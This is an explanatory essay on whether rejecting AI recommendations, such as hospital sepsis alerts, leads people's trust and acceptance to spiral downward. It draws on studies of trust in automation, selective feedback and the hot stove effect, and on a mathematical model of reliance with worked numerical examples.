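# How low acceptance of AI recommendations can erode trust and lower acceptance further

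## Trust, acceptance and the argument for a downward spiral

Many AI systems make recommendations but leave the final decision to a person. For example, hospital software flags a patient who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do. People reject many AI recommendations. A common worry is that someone who rarely follows a system's advice rarely sees it work, so they trust the system less and follow its advice even less.

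The worry about a downward spiral conflates two outcomes. Trust may stay low because nothing raises it, or it may keep falling because something lowers it. If trust has merely stalled, a hospital needs to get its staff to look at the system again, but if something is lowering trust, another look could make things worse until the hospital finds the cause.

### One turn of the loop

Hundreds of American hospitals use a sepsis alert from Epic, which sells electronic health records. For *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses in Chicago about working with the alert. Based on their combined answers, an evening on a ward might go as follows.

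A doctor is busy with a patient who needs her urgently when an alert opens on her screen about a different patient. She saw him an hour ago and he looked well. The alert doesn't make clear what triggered it. She closes it, and the software offers no way to open it again. (The interviewees gave both of her reasons for dismissing alerts: the clash with their own assessment, and the interruption of urgent care.)

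If the alert was right, the man gets worse overnight, a colleague examines him and starts antibiotics, and nobody thinks back to the alert the doctor closed at seven o'clock. If it was wrong, the man is fine in the morning, and the doctor remembers a needless interruption. Either way, she has not seen the alert do any good, so she has no new reason to heed the next one and perhaps one more reason to ignore it.

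The interviews contain a hint that this happens. All five people who saw the alert once a day or less viewed it favourably, compared with one of the five who saw it several times a day. But ten people is a very small sample, and the frequent users may have worked where the alert was less useful. For instance, staff described it as counterproductive after surgery, where sepsis alerts were predictable.

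### What the words mean

Researchers still use the definition of trust from *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people come to rely on machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is the behaviour of using the system or acting on its output. In their account, a person's beliefs about a system shape their trust, and trust shapes what they intend to do. Time pressure, effort and circumstances then determine whether they do it.

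People accept a recommendation when they follow it and override it when they decide against it. The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations they accept. Computer logs can miss overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses in a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, 182 of which the log recorded as accepted. In many of those 182 cases, the doctor had dropped the order and then prescribed the same drug to the same patient within 48 hours. Once the team counted such cases as overrides, at most 27 accepted alerts remained.

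Self-confidence, a person's belief in their ability to do the task without the system, can matter as much as trust. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to do the job by hand. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers who knew the city than among those who did not. In another experiment they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. People also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when they would accept the same or worse advice from another person.

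People's acceptance of recommendations often doesn't match their trust in them. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, from early 2026, reports that colleagues of Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, distrust the alerts that a central monitoring team sends them. Mitchell estimates that about half are false alarms, but the staff check every one because hospital policy requires it.

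Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, did the reverse. A sepsis alert came up for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys couldn't clear the fluid well enough, and it could have ended up in her lungs. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Hart could have refused just as firmly after looking at the patient even if he thought the alert was excellent in general.

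People may also use a source they distrust because it is convenient. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking stupid. The students used AI chatbots constantly despite doubting them. One called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. An acceptance rate, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of how much people trust a system.

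### Lee and See's closed loop

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop, in which each affects the other. An operator who does not trust a system is unlikely to use it. Without using it, the operator loses a chance to watch it work and may learn little about what it can do, so trust is unlikely to grow.

How much low acceptance affects later trust depends on what people can see of a system while they are not relying on it. Lee and See note that an operator running a pump by hand cannot see what its automatic controller can do, whereas a display that marks possible targets stays in view even when the operator ignores the marks. They suggest that the pump operator's lack of information is one reason why trust did not fully recover in an earlier experiment after the automation became more reliable. An AI recommendation falls between these two cases. A doctor sees the advice but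 may learn whether it was right only if she follows it, a condition called selective feedback.

A loop like this can magnify small differences. For example, two operators might each hand the pump over to the controller only if their trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, is above 50. If one starts at 52 and the other at 48, the difference would hardly show up on a questionnaire, but the first will use automatic control and the second manual. The first operator sees the controller work and comes to trust it much more. The second doesn't see it work, and Lee and See write that such a person's trust "might decline". They think this mechanism may explain why people in experiments differ so much in their trust, and why some end up using only the automation and others only manual control.

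Feedback between trust and use can also increase trust, so it doesn't necessarily lead people to reject AI. People monitor a highly trusted system less often, so they may miss its occasional faults and trust it even more. Biswas (2026) makes a similar point about groups in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. People who follow nearly identical rules can end up using AI well, overusing it or sharing a general scepticism. In the simulations, the runaway process led people to accept AI answers without checking them.

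### The argument, step by step

The case for a downward spiral has four premises.

1. Low trust leads a person to reject the system's recommendations.
2. Rejection reduces or distorts the evidence that the person gets about the system.
3. Trust then fails to recover, or it falls.
4. Lower trust leads to more rejection.

Whether the argument works depends almost entirely on the "or" in premise 3. Suppose the doctor on the ward believes that 30% of sepsis alerts are right, and would act on them only if she believed that at least 40% were. In fact 60% are. She dismisses every alert and never finds out whether any of them were right, so her estimate stays at 30%. Nothing corrects this error, but nothing lowers her estimate further either. Premise 4 doesn't apply, because it requires trust to have fallen and hers has stayed the same.

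This is a low-trust equilibrium, a state in which low trust and low use keep each other in place. Missing evidence is enough to produce this equilibrium, but not a downward spiral, in which each round of rejection leads to lower trust and more rejection in the next. For a spiral, something else must lower the doctor's estimate while she is learning nothing representative about the alerts. Distorted evidence would lower it. If she can tell when an ignored alert was false (the patient is fine) but never credits an ignored alert that was right, her private tally gets worse every week, however good the system is. Complaints from colleagues could also lower her estimate, as could a system that got worse because people had stopped using it.

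For the decline to be a spiral, the doctor's rejections must also cause her loss of trust. If the alerts are simply bad, her trust will fall, but it would have fallen at least as fast if she had followed them all. Calling that decline a spiral wrongly blames her rejections instead of the alerts.

Lee and See make both claims without separating them. Where they introduce the loop, they say only that trust is unlikely to grow. A few pages later they write that a distrusted system goes unused and so "becomes even less trusted and less used", which is a spiral. They suggest that this may explain the finding that when a system starts out unreliable and then improves, people's trust and reliance stay lower than they otherwise would. But a low-trust equilibrium would also explain this finding, without any downward force, because trust that lags behind an improving system has failed to rise.

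Premises 1 and 4 both assume that behaviour follows trust, and the support for this is weaker than one might expect. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations and found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. On average the correlation was quite low. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators juggle four simulated flight tasks with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted how much they used it. The kind of task and the workload did. (Seventeen people is a small group in which to look for a relationship, so a failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.)

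These results mostly compare different people, though, while the loop concerns one person over time. A cautious pilot may use automation less than colleagues who trust it equally, and still use it even less when her own trust drops. Lee and See report an experiment that followed operators over time, in which an equation for changing trust accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in their reliance. But Patton and Wickens also found that in experiments that deliberately varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual dependence. If the same holds when reliability falls, acceptance will fall by less than people's stated trust suggests, and the loop will progress more slowly than the argument alone implies.

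Few experiments have measured the whole cycle, in which low acceptance erodes trust and lower trust reduces acceptance further. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and noted that most score each interaction separately. How reliance develops over time remains under-explored.

### When rejection is the right answer

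Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is better than one's own judgment and rejecting it when it is worse. If a system is right 70% of the time, someone who would be right 60% of the time alone should generally follow it, but someone who would be right 80% of the time should generally not, unless they can tell which of its recommendations are good. If that second person begins by following the system and gradually stops, their acceptance rate falls because they have learned that they are more accurate than the system.

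There are four possibilities for a single recommendation. The numbers in brackets are Park and colleagues' counts from Seoul, in which "right" means the alert suited the patient's condition.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (13) | Under-reliance (15) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (8) | Appropriate rejection (340) |

Doctors overrode 92.9% of the medication alerts that Park and colleagues studied, but this need not mean that they had lost trust in the system. Reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, because nearly all the alerts were wrong for the patient. The system applied fixed rules about doses, age and kidney function and took little account of the individual. In six cases, the reviewers could not judge the doctor's response. The proportions are weak evidence about medication alerts in general,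 because Park and colleagues drew their sample from 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be poor. The reviewers also agreed only moderately with one another about the alerts, and less about the doctors' responses.

The evidence on better alerts is more mixed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction warnings in American primary care between 2009 and 2011, screened to minimize unimportant ones. Providers accepted 40% of them. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 providers who overrode most, and considered 68.2% appropriate. The remaining overrides, almost a third, were mistakes, and some put patients at risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The acceptance rate alone could not show how many overrides were mistakes.

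The table sorts decisions by how they turned out, so it can class a sensible decision as a mistake. Someone who rightly follows a system that is correct nine times in ten will still land in the over-reliance cell when the system is wrong. The table also cannot distinguish relying on advice from happening to agree with it. If a doctor has already decided to lower a dose and then sees an alert recommending the same, she counts as having accepted advice that she never used. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

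Only 28 of the Seoul alerts were right, and doctors overrode 15 of them. These 15 cases matter most for the loop. Park and colleagues suggest that after so many useless alerts, doctors overrode the useful ones out of habit. Their data cannot confirm this because they did not follow individual doctors over time. If this is correct, the doctors had accurately learned that most alerts were useless, but some of their patients lost the benefit of the few that were right.

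## How rejection hides evidence that the system works

Premise 2 is that rejecting recommendations reduces or distorts what a person learns about the system. A nurse who acts on a false alarm draws blood, calls a doctor and, within hours, gets results that show the alert wasted her time. But if she dismisses a correct alert, she may never find out that it was right, like the doctor on the evening ward.

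Such selective feedback doesn't always make people too pessimistic. If the nurse followed every third alert, whatever she thought of it, she would have fewer cases to judge by, but they would be representative. The bias arises when her opinion of the system determines how many cases she sees, or when she guesses the outcomes she didn't see.

### Strangers in a trust game

*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested whether this asymmetry explains why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People discover their mistake when they trust a cheat, but not when they refuse to trust an honest stranger, because they never see that the stranger would have honoured the trust.

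In the study Jeremy Dean describes in *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants each received €7.50. They watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided each time whether to keep the money or hand it over. Money handed over grew to €30, which the stranger either shared equally or kept. Handing it over therefore paid more on average than keeping it if more than half of the strangers shared.

One group of participants heard nothing about what the strangers did. The second heard only about the strangers they had trusted with the money, as usually happens in life. The third heard about every stranger, including those they had turned down.

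Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share, but 80% did. Those who learned what every stranger chose raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time, growing more trusting as the session went on. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that the other two groups failed to notice they had been too suspicious. It also says that the bias "vanished" with full feedback, but 71% is still nine points too low, so the original paper's word, "reduced", fits the numbers better.

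Partial feedback helped surprisingly little. A participant who trusted half of the strangers, and was no better than chance at picking the honest ones, would have seen about 22 of her 28 chosen strangers share. She should have learned from this that people were far more honest than she had thought. Missing evidence alone doesn't explain why someone like her would go on believing that only half were honest.

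People may fill in the outcomes they don't see. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, found that people who learn from selective feedback use what they know about the task to reconstruct their experience, rather than just recording the outcomes they see. Three later experiments, reported in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?*, supported the more specific idea that when people don't see an outcome, they remember the case as having the outcome they thought most likely. The participant above turned down 28 strangers, presumably because she expected them to keep the money. If she remembers all 28 as cheats, her tally is 22 honest strangers out of 56, or about 40%, which is lower than where she started.

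In this way, rejection could lower trust rather than just leave it unchanged. Suppose a system's recommendations are right 80% of the time, and a doctor follows half of them and assumes the rest are wrong. She will think the system is right 40% of the time. If she then follows only 40% of its recommendations, her estimate will fall to 32%, then 26%, and so on towards zero, even though the system hasn't changed. This calculation assumes that she follows advice exactly as often as she believes it is right, a strong assumption that the memory experiments did not test.

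Elwin and colleagues' main result is also more reassuring than this example, because selective feedback did not impair people's performance in their task. Someone who knows a task well may fill the gaps in feedback with good guesses, and an experienced doctor is often right that the alert she dismissed was false.

### From strangers to machines

Participants in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment judged other people's honesty, whereas users of an AI system judge its accuracy. The result carries over only if a user starts with too low an opinion of the system, because hidden outcomes can only preserve an existing error. She must also rely on the recommendations she accepts for evidence, without colleagues or published tests that would reveal her mistake.

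Many users instead start with too high an opinion of AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI chatbot, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In one experiment, the chatbot was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had given with great confidence.

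Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. Of these, 67% gave in to the chatbot with the perfect record and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Among students who never learned the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students' reliance on the chatbot generally started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues showed people either every outcome or none, so they did not test selective feedback. But their results suggest that hiding outcomes can just as easily keep people trusting a system too much as too little.

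People can sometimes judge an adviser from the advice itself, without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people guessed the dates of historical events and received advice. They could apparently recognise a poor adviser without learning the true dates, perhaps because some of the advice was absurd, as a date of 1450 for the American constitution would be. A doctor may likewise gain or lose respect for a system by reading its recommendations, including those she rejects.

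Distrust between people may also reinforce itself in a way that distrust of an AI system does not, because the system has no motive to become less trustworthy when a doctor overrides it. Fetchenhauer and colleagues suggest that people may see little reason to be trustworthy towards someone who doesn't trust them anyway. In a project that Psychologie Aktuell described in *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, they predicted that trust and trustworthiness would both decline steadily in repeated games if players learned nothing about each other's behaviour.

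### The hot stove effect

Part of the mechanism doesn't depend on what a person is learning about, which is the best reason to expect it to apply to AI. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. They keep trying an option they overrate and discover their mistake, but they stop trying one they underrate, so they don't discover that mistake.

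Suppose a manager can consult two forecasting systems, A and B, each of which is right 70% of the time. She tries each once. A is right and B is wrong, and from then on she consults whichever has the better record. A's record falls from 100% towards 70% as it makes errors, but it can never reach zero because A has already been right once. B's record stays at zero, so she never consults B again. The chance that exactly one of two such systems errs on its first trial is 42%.

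A more patient manager hardly does better. If she starts by crediting each system with two imaginary successes and one imaginary failure, then after the first trials A's record is three successes out of four and B's is two out of four. She will go back to B only if A's record drops below 50%, which would take three more failures than successes from A. A system that is right 70% of the time has a (0.3/0.7)³, or about 8%, chance of ever falling that far.

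In both versions, the manager's opinion of B falls once, after B's error, and then stays at that level. The hot stove effect therefore explains well why her trust stays low, but it does not by itself explain why her trust would keep falling.

People rarely ignore a system altogether, although earlier theory had assumed that they might. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that using an option less is enough to produce the bias. In the paper's example, an option's results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of one. A learner observes two results, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative.

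If the first two results average +1, ten new results dilute them and shrink the overall average to about 1/6. If the first two average −1, the single new result shrinks the overall average only to about −2/3. Across many learners, the final estimates average −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate. Denrell proves that the average estimate is too low for any distribution of results, as long as a better first impression leads to a larger second sample.

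Someone who still follows the occasional recommendation will eventually recover, because the bias fades as results accumulate. Giving each result its proper statistical weight also helps, but only partly. In Denrell's analysis, learners who do this have beliefs that are right on average, but when the quantities are normally distributed, more than half of these learners still end up with beliefs below the average, while a minority end up further above it.

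In Denrell's example, the average estimate across all learners falls from zero to −0.141, even though those with a bad first impression tend to become slightly less pessimistic. Those with a good first impression lose most of their optimism, which outweighs this small recovery. Something similar could happen on a hospital ward. As months pass, more nurses have had a bad experience with an alert and stopped following it, so the ward's acceptance rate drifts down. A chart of that rate would look like a downward spiral, even though each nurse's trust fell once and then stayed the same. In *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of this research, Denrell similarly explains that people take fewer risks as they gain experience because they become more likely to have had a bad result and stopped.

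Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits*, found that people asked an AI for advice less often as an experiment went on. Forty participants judged 240 times whether a cloud of dots was moving mainly left or right. After giving a first answer, they could ask the AI for advice and then change their minds. When they didn't ask, they learned whether their own answer was right, but not what the AI would have advised. The AI was right 81% of the time and the participants' first answers 69% of the time, so most people would have gained by asking. Some stopped asking after a few trials, while others kept asking to the end.

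Kumar and colleagues then simulated 40 people who all started with the same beliefs. Each kept count of how often they and the AI had been right. They asked for advice when an optimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy, minus a small penalty for the trouble of asking, was higher than an equally optimistic estimate of their own. Luck alone turned some of these identical people into regular users and others into non-users. One asked on the first trial, got a wrong answer and never asked again.

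That single error mattered so much partly because the simulated people began with almost no opinion of the AI. Someone who had read that it was 81% accurate would have been less discouraged by the error. In the model, people may also stop asking for good advice without seeing an early error, because asking takes time and effort. The real participants may have stopped for that reason, so the decline in their requests only suggests a hot stove effect.

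Other experiments contradict the effect. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert gave people choices between options whose payoffs changed over time. Contrary to the hot stove effect, the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. Perhaps people retry a disappointing option when they know it may have improved. If so, users who hear that a company has updated its AI system might give it another chance.

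### What stays visible after an override

Whether an override hides anything depends on the setting.

| Recommendation | What the person sees after an override | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for rain | The weather | None |
| Check this patient for sepsis | The patient's later condition, after whatever care others gave | Some, especially about correct alerts |
| Let the controller run the pump | How the pump runs by hand | All, while the controller is off |
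| Take a biopsy | No laboratory result, though a tumour may show itself later | Most, at least for a time |
| Charge €12 | Sales at the price actually charged | All, for that occasion |

Premise 2 fails completely for the weather forecast. Someone who never takes an umbrella can still learn that the forecast is excellent, because they see whether it rains. Many laboratory experiments also show users the outcome whatever they decide. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, users learn after every case whether they and the AI were right. If researchers find no spiral in such an experiment, that is only weak evidence that there would be none in a hospital where nobody follows up the dismissed alerts.

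In both the biopsy and pricing examples, nobody learns whether the rejected recommendation was right, but for different reasons. The patient either had a tumour or didn't, and a laboratory test could have shown which if the doctor had taken tissue. Nobody can count the customers who would have bought at €12, because no customer saw that price. The shop could charge €12 next month, but demand may have changed by then.

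The biopsy example also shows that evidence can depend on whether a person acts rather than on whether she agrees with the machine. *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, a Neuroscience News summary of modelling research by de Véricourt and Gurkan, reports that people often don't learn whether a machine was right when they take no follow-up action. A doctor who declines a recommended biopsy gets no result, but one who takes a biopsy against the system's advice gets a result she would have missed by accepting it. Premise 2 therefore fits systems that mostly call for action, such as alerts, and can fail or even reverse for systems that mostly advise against it.

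Acting on a warning can also hide evidence of whether it was correct. If a mechanic replaces a part because a system predicted that it would break, she removes the part before it can fail. Unless she inspects it, she can't tell whether replacing it prevented an engine failure or was unnecessary.

People also learn from their own failures. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin analysed 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm. They used it less after it made a mistake and more after they made one themselves, and their own mistakes had the larger effect. A patient who overrides a suggested dose doesn't see what that dose would have done, but if her own choice goes badly, she has a reason to try the algorithm next time. In this setting, overriding can lead people back to the system. Lin found the same tendency in a laboratory experiment with repeated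 decisions, but in one-off decisions people were more forgiving of human errors than of the algorithm's.

Finally, friends and bosses can expose people to things they would not have chosen, as Denrell's overview points out. The intensive care nurses in Scientific American's report distrust their monitoring team's alerts, but hospital policy requires them to check every one. They therefore see the correct alerts as well as the false ones, and could notice if the alerts improved.

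## A mathematical model of trust that recovers or stays low

Lee and See described the loop between trust and use in words, and their description allows for both a low-trust equilibrium and a spiral. Equations make it easier to see which assumptions lead to which outcome. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) turns the loop into a computational model. It extends decision field theory, a mathematical account of how a preference builds up while a person deliberates, from single decisions to a sequence in which each choice affects what the operator sees before making the next one.

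### From belief to decision

The model describes an operator who can run a plant by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Time passes in steps, numbered n. The controller's true capability is C, and the operator's belief about that capability is B. In the examples below, both range from 0 to 1.

When she can see how the controller performs, her belief moves towards the truth:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

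The number b₁ measures how poorly the display conveys the controller's capability. If b₁ is 1, she learns the true capability in a single step, but if it is 100, she barely notices gradual changes in it.

When she cannot see how the controller performs, her belief moves back towards B(0), the belief she held at the start:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n − 1)]

The parameter b₀ sets how slowly her belief returns to her first impression. If b₀ is 1, her belief returns at once. If b₀ is 50, it takes about 34 steps to go halfway back, and if b₀ is very large, it barely moves.

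Trust then follows belief, with a delay:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

T is trust, s is the weight of the new belief, and ε is a random fluctuation that averages zero. If s is 0.5, trust moves halfway to the new belief at each step, so it takes time to fall after a fault and to recover after a repair. This delay is called inertia.

Self-confidence, SC, follows an equation of the same form, based on the operator's belief about how well she controls the plant by hand. Her preference for the automatic controller, P, is the difference between the two:

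P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

She switches to automatic control when P rises above a threshold, θ, and to manual control when P falls below −θ. Between those values, she stays in her current mode.

Suppose an operator is running the plant by hand. Her self-confidence stays at 0.5 and her threshold is 0.27. The controller's capability is 0.9, but she initially believes it is 0.3, and her trust also starts at 0.3. In this example, b₁ is 2, s is 0.5 and there are no random fluctuations. If a display shows her what the controller can do, her belief rises to 0.60, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.86 over four steps. Her trust rises more slowly, to 0.45, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.79. At the fourth step, her trust exceeds her self-confidence by more than 0.27, so she switches to automatic control. If she can see the controller's performance only while she is using it, her belief and trust both stay at 0.3 and she never switches.

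Because of the threshold, two operators who start with equal trust in the controller can also end up with different levels of trust. With these numbers, an operator whose trust is between 0.23 and 0.77 stays in her current mode. Her trust rises towards 0.9 if she is using the controller, because she sees how good it is, but drifts towards 0.3 if she is working by hand and cannot see it. Both outcomes are stable, even though the controller is excellent.

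### The test in a juice plant

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. The operators controlled two pumps and a heater, by hand or automatically, and tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning or having to recycle it. Each trial lasted four minutes and began in automatic control, but operators could switch at any time. After a run of normal trials, faults disrupted either the automatic or the manual control and grew larger over ten trials. Later, faults disrupted the other mode. Some operators heard a sound that tracked the state of the plant, while others heard meaningless noise.

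The model accounted for 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in how much operators used automatic control in the four combinations of fault order and sound type. Gao and Lee fitted some of the model's parameters to these data, so the percentages show how well the model can reproduce these operators' behaviour, which is easier than predicting how new operators will behave.

The model's fit depended heavily on the threshold. Real operators usually spent a whole trial in one mode. Without a threshold, simulated operators kept switching back and forth, and the fit fell to 6% in the condition that Gao and Lee used for these comparisons. When the threshold was 0.7 instead of 0.27, they never switched, and the fit fell to 4%. Trust's inertia mattered much less. When Gao and Lee removed it by setting s to 1, the model still accounted for 77% of the variance, compared with 79% before. Behaviour was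 still slow to change because belief changed gradually and the threshold discouraged switching.

People's own ratings are better evidence that trust has inertia. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Lee and Moray in which people running a similar plant rated their trust after each of 60 trials. Lee and Moray's equation predicts trust from trust on the previous trial and the plant's recent performance and faults. Gao and Lee took their value of 0.5 for s from that work. Their model's trust values then tracked the ratings of operators in the juice plant fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90.

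The model also produced a steep, S-shaped link between preference and use. On the curve that Gao and Lee fitted to the results, simulated operators had about a 25% chance of using automatic control when their trust was 0.3 below their self-confidence, and about an 88% chance when it was 0.3 above. Earlier experiments with real operators had found the same general shape.

### When nobody sees the repair

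Gao and Lee then ran a separate simulation, with no real operators, of an automatic controller that normally outperformed manual control. The controller developed faults that made it worse, then returned to normal. They compared a controller whose performance was always visible with one whose performance the simulated operators could see only while using it.

Use fell in the same way in both versions while the faults lasted. After the repair, operators who could always see the controller's performance noticed the improvement and went back to using the controller. Those who could see its performance only during use were slower to return, because many were now working by hand and could not see that it had improved. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference might explain why people in some experiments returned promptly to automation that had recovered, unlike the pump operators Lee and See discuss.

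The simulation supports the idea of a low-trust equilibrium better than a downward spiral. The drift in belief probably helped these operators to recover. They had started out favouring automatic control, so once they abandoned it, their belief would have drifted back up towards that first impression. Under the same equation, belief drifts down only if a person's first impression was worse than their current belief.

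### A simplified example with two outcomes

The following illustration is much simpler than Gao and Lee's model, but it lets acceptance change gradually, because a doctor who receives alerts all day can follow a third of them one week and a quarter the next. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who has switched to manual control has already rejected the controller completely, so her acceptance cannot fall further.

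Suppose the alerts' true capability is 0.9, the doctor's first impression of them was 0.3, and her self-confidence is fixed at 0.6. The share of alerts she accepts, a, depends on how her trust compares with her self-confidence:

a = 1/(1 + exp(−k(T − 0.6)))

This is an S-shaped curve. When trust equals self-confidence, she accepts half of the alerts. A larger k makes the curve steeper, so a small change in trust changes her acceptance more.

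The alerts she accepts pull her trust towards 0.9, because she sees how good they are. Those she rejects pull it towards 0.3, because without evidence she reverts to her first impression. The combined pull is towards 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a), or 0.3 + 0.6a, and her trust covers half of the distance in each round:

next T = T + 0.5 × [0.3 + 0.6a − T]

With k = 15, two doctors who start only 0.1 apart end up in very different places.

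| Round | Trust, starting at 0.55 | Alerts accepted | Trust, starting at 0.65 | Alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 32% | 0.65 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 23% | 0.68 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 14% | 0.72 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 8% | 0.77 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 4% | 0.81 | 96% |
| Eventually | about 0.31 | 1% | about 0.89 | 99% |

The trust of the doctor who starts at 0.55 spirals downward, even though the alerts never get worse. The same rules increase trust for the doctor who starts at 0.65.

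With k = 5, the spiral disappears. A doctor whose trust starts at 0.55 accepts 44% of the alerts, which raises her trust slightly, to 0.556. After ten rounds it is about 0.59. If her trust starts at 0.65, it falls at the same rate. In both cases it ends up at 0.6, where she accepts half of the alerts.

### The condition for a tipping point

Trust of 0.6 is a balance point for any value of k. A doctor with this level of trust accepts half of the alerts, so her trust stays at 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. Whether small differences from 0.6 grow depends on how trust changes near that point.

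Suppose her trust is 0.6 + x, where x is small. An S-shaped curve of this kind has a slope of k/4 at its midpoint, so she accepts about 1/2 + (k/4)x of the alerts. Putting this into 0.3 + 0.6a shows that her trust is now heading for

0.6 + (0.6k/4)x

If 0.6k/4 is greater than 1, this target is further from 0.6 than she already is, so her trust moves away from the balance point. If it is less than 1, her trust moves back. The condition for a tipping point is therefore

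0.6k/4 > 1, or k > 6.67

With k = 15 the left-hand side is 2.25, and with k = 5 it is 0.75. The 0.6 is the gap between the alerts' true capability and the doctor's first impression of them. A tipping point therefore requires a large gap, a steep response to trust, or some of both. Inertia doesn't appear in the condition. If trust covered a tenth of the distance in each round instead of half, the doctors' trust would diverge more slowly but settle at the same levels.

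Even when k is large enough, there are two stable outcomes only if self-confidence is within a certain range, which is about 0.5 to 0.7 when k = 15. Whatever their initial trust, doctors with self-confidence below that range end up accepting nearly every alert, and those above it end up rejecting nearly every alert. For example, if a doctor's self-confidence is 0.75, the few alerts she rejects at first are enough to start lowering her trust, which falls from a perfectly accurate 0.90 to 0.87, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.71, 0.61 and 0.49 over seven rounds.

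Biswas derived a condition of the same form for a population in which seeing others use AI answers unchecked makes doing so more attractive. The strength of this social influence, multiplied by how decisively people choose the better-looking option, must exceed 4. (The condition for the doctors can likewise be written as 0.6k > 4.) As with the doctors, exceeding 4 is necessary but not sufficient. When Biswas simulated users who differed in ability and faced random variation in their tasks, populations ended up the same whether they started with high or low trust, even when the product reached 18. Reliance changed gradually, without a sharp tipping point.

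It is unclear whether real people respond steeply enough. The curve from Gao and Lee's simulations has a steepness of 5.13, which is too shallow for a tipping point in the example. At that steepness, a tipping point would require a gap of more than 0.78 between capability and first impression. But the curve averages many simulated operators, each of whom switches abruptly at a threshold. Because they switch at different times, the average slopes gently, and an individual may be much more sensitive to small changes in trust than the curve suggests. However, Patton and Wickens found a weak average correlation between trust and dependence, which is a reason to expect shallow curves for many people.

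People can come to differ greatly in how much they trust the same system. *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023) describes an experiment in which 24 people chose procedures for removing carbon dioxide from a simulated space station, with advice from a conversational assistant. Their average trust rating was 5.8 out of 7 when the assistant was reliable and 4.4 when it was unreliable. The ratings were also much more spread out when it was unreliable, because some people's trust held steady while others' dropped sharply. Questionnaires about complacency and general readiness to trust machines explained almost none of the variation.

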